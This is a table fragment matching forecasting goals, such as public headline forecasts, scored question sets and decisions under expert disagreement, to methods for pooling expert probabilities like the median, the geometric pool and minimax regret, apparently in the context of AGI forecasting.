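| A headline forecast for the public | Median curve, with the middle half of forecasts | Readers want the typical view, and extreme answers are mostly noise |
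| Forecasting many short-run questions for a score | Geometric pool | Experts' errors are mostly noise in log odds, and nobody says 0% or 100% |
| Many similar questions with a stable base rate | Geometric pool, extremized around that rate | Experts start from that rate and have different evidence |
| A plan to update on shared news | Density version of the geometric pool | Experts agree on what the news implies, and their weights should not change |
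| A choice on which experts disagree about payoffs | Average probabilities and payoffs separately, then choose | Different people's payoffs are comparable |
| Avoiding a very bad result under any expert's view | The option with the smallest worst-case regret | The truth lies within the range of the forecasts |
| A decision that can wait | Separate forecasts, with weights that change as evidence arrives | Useful evidence will arrive before AGI does |
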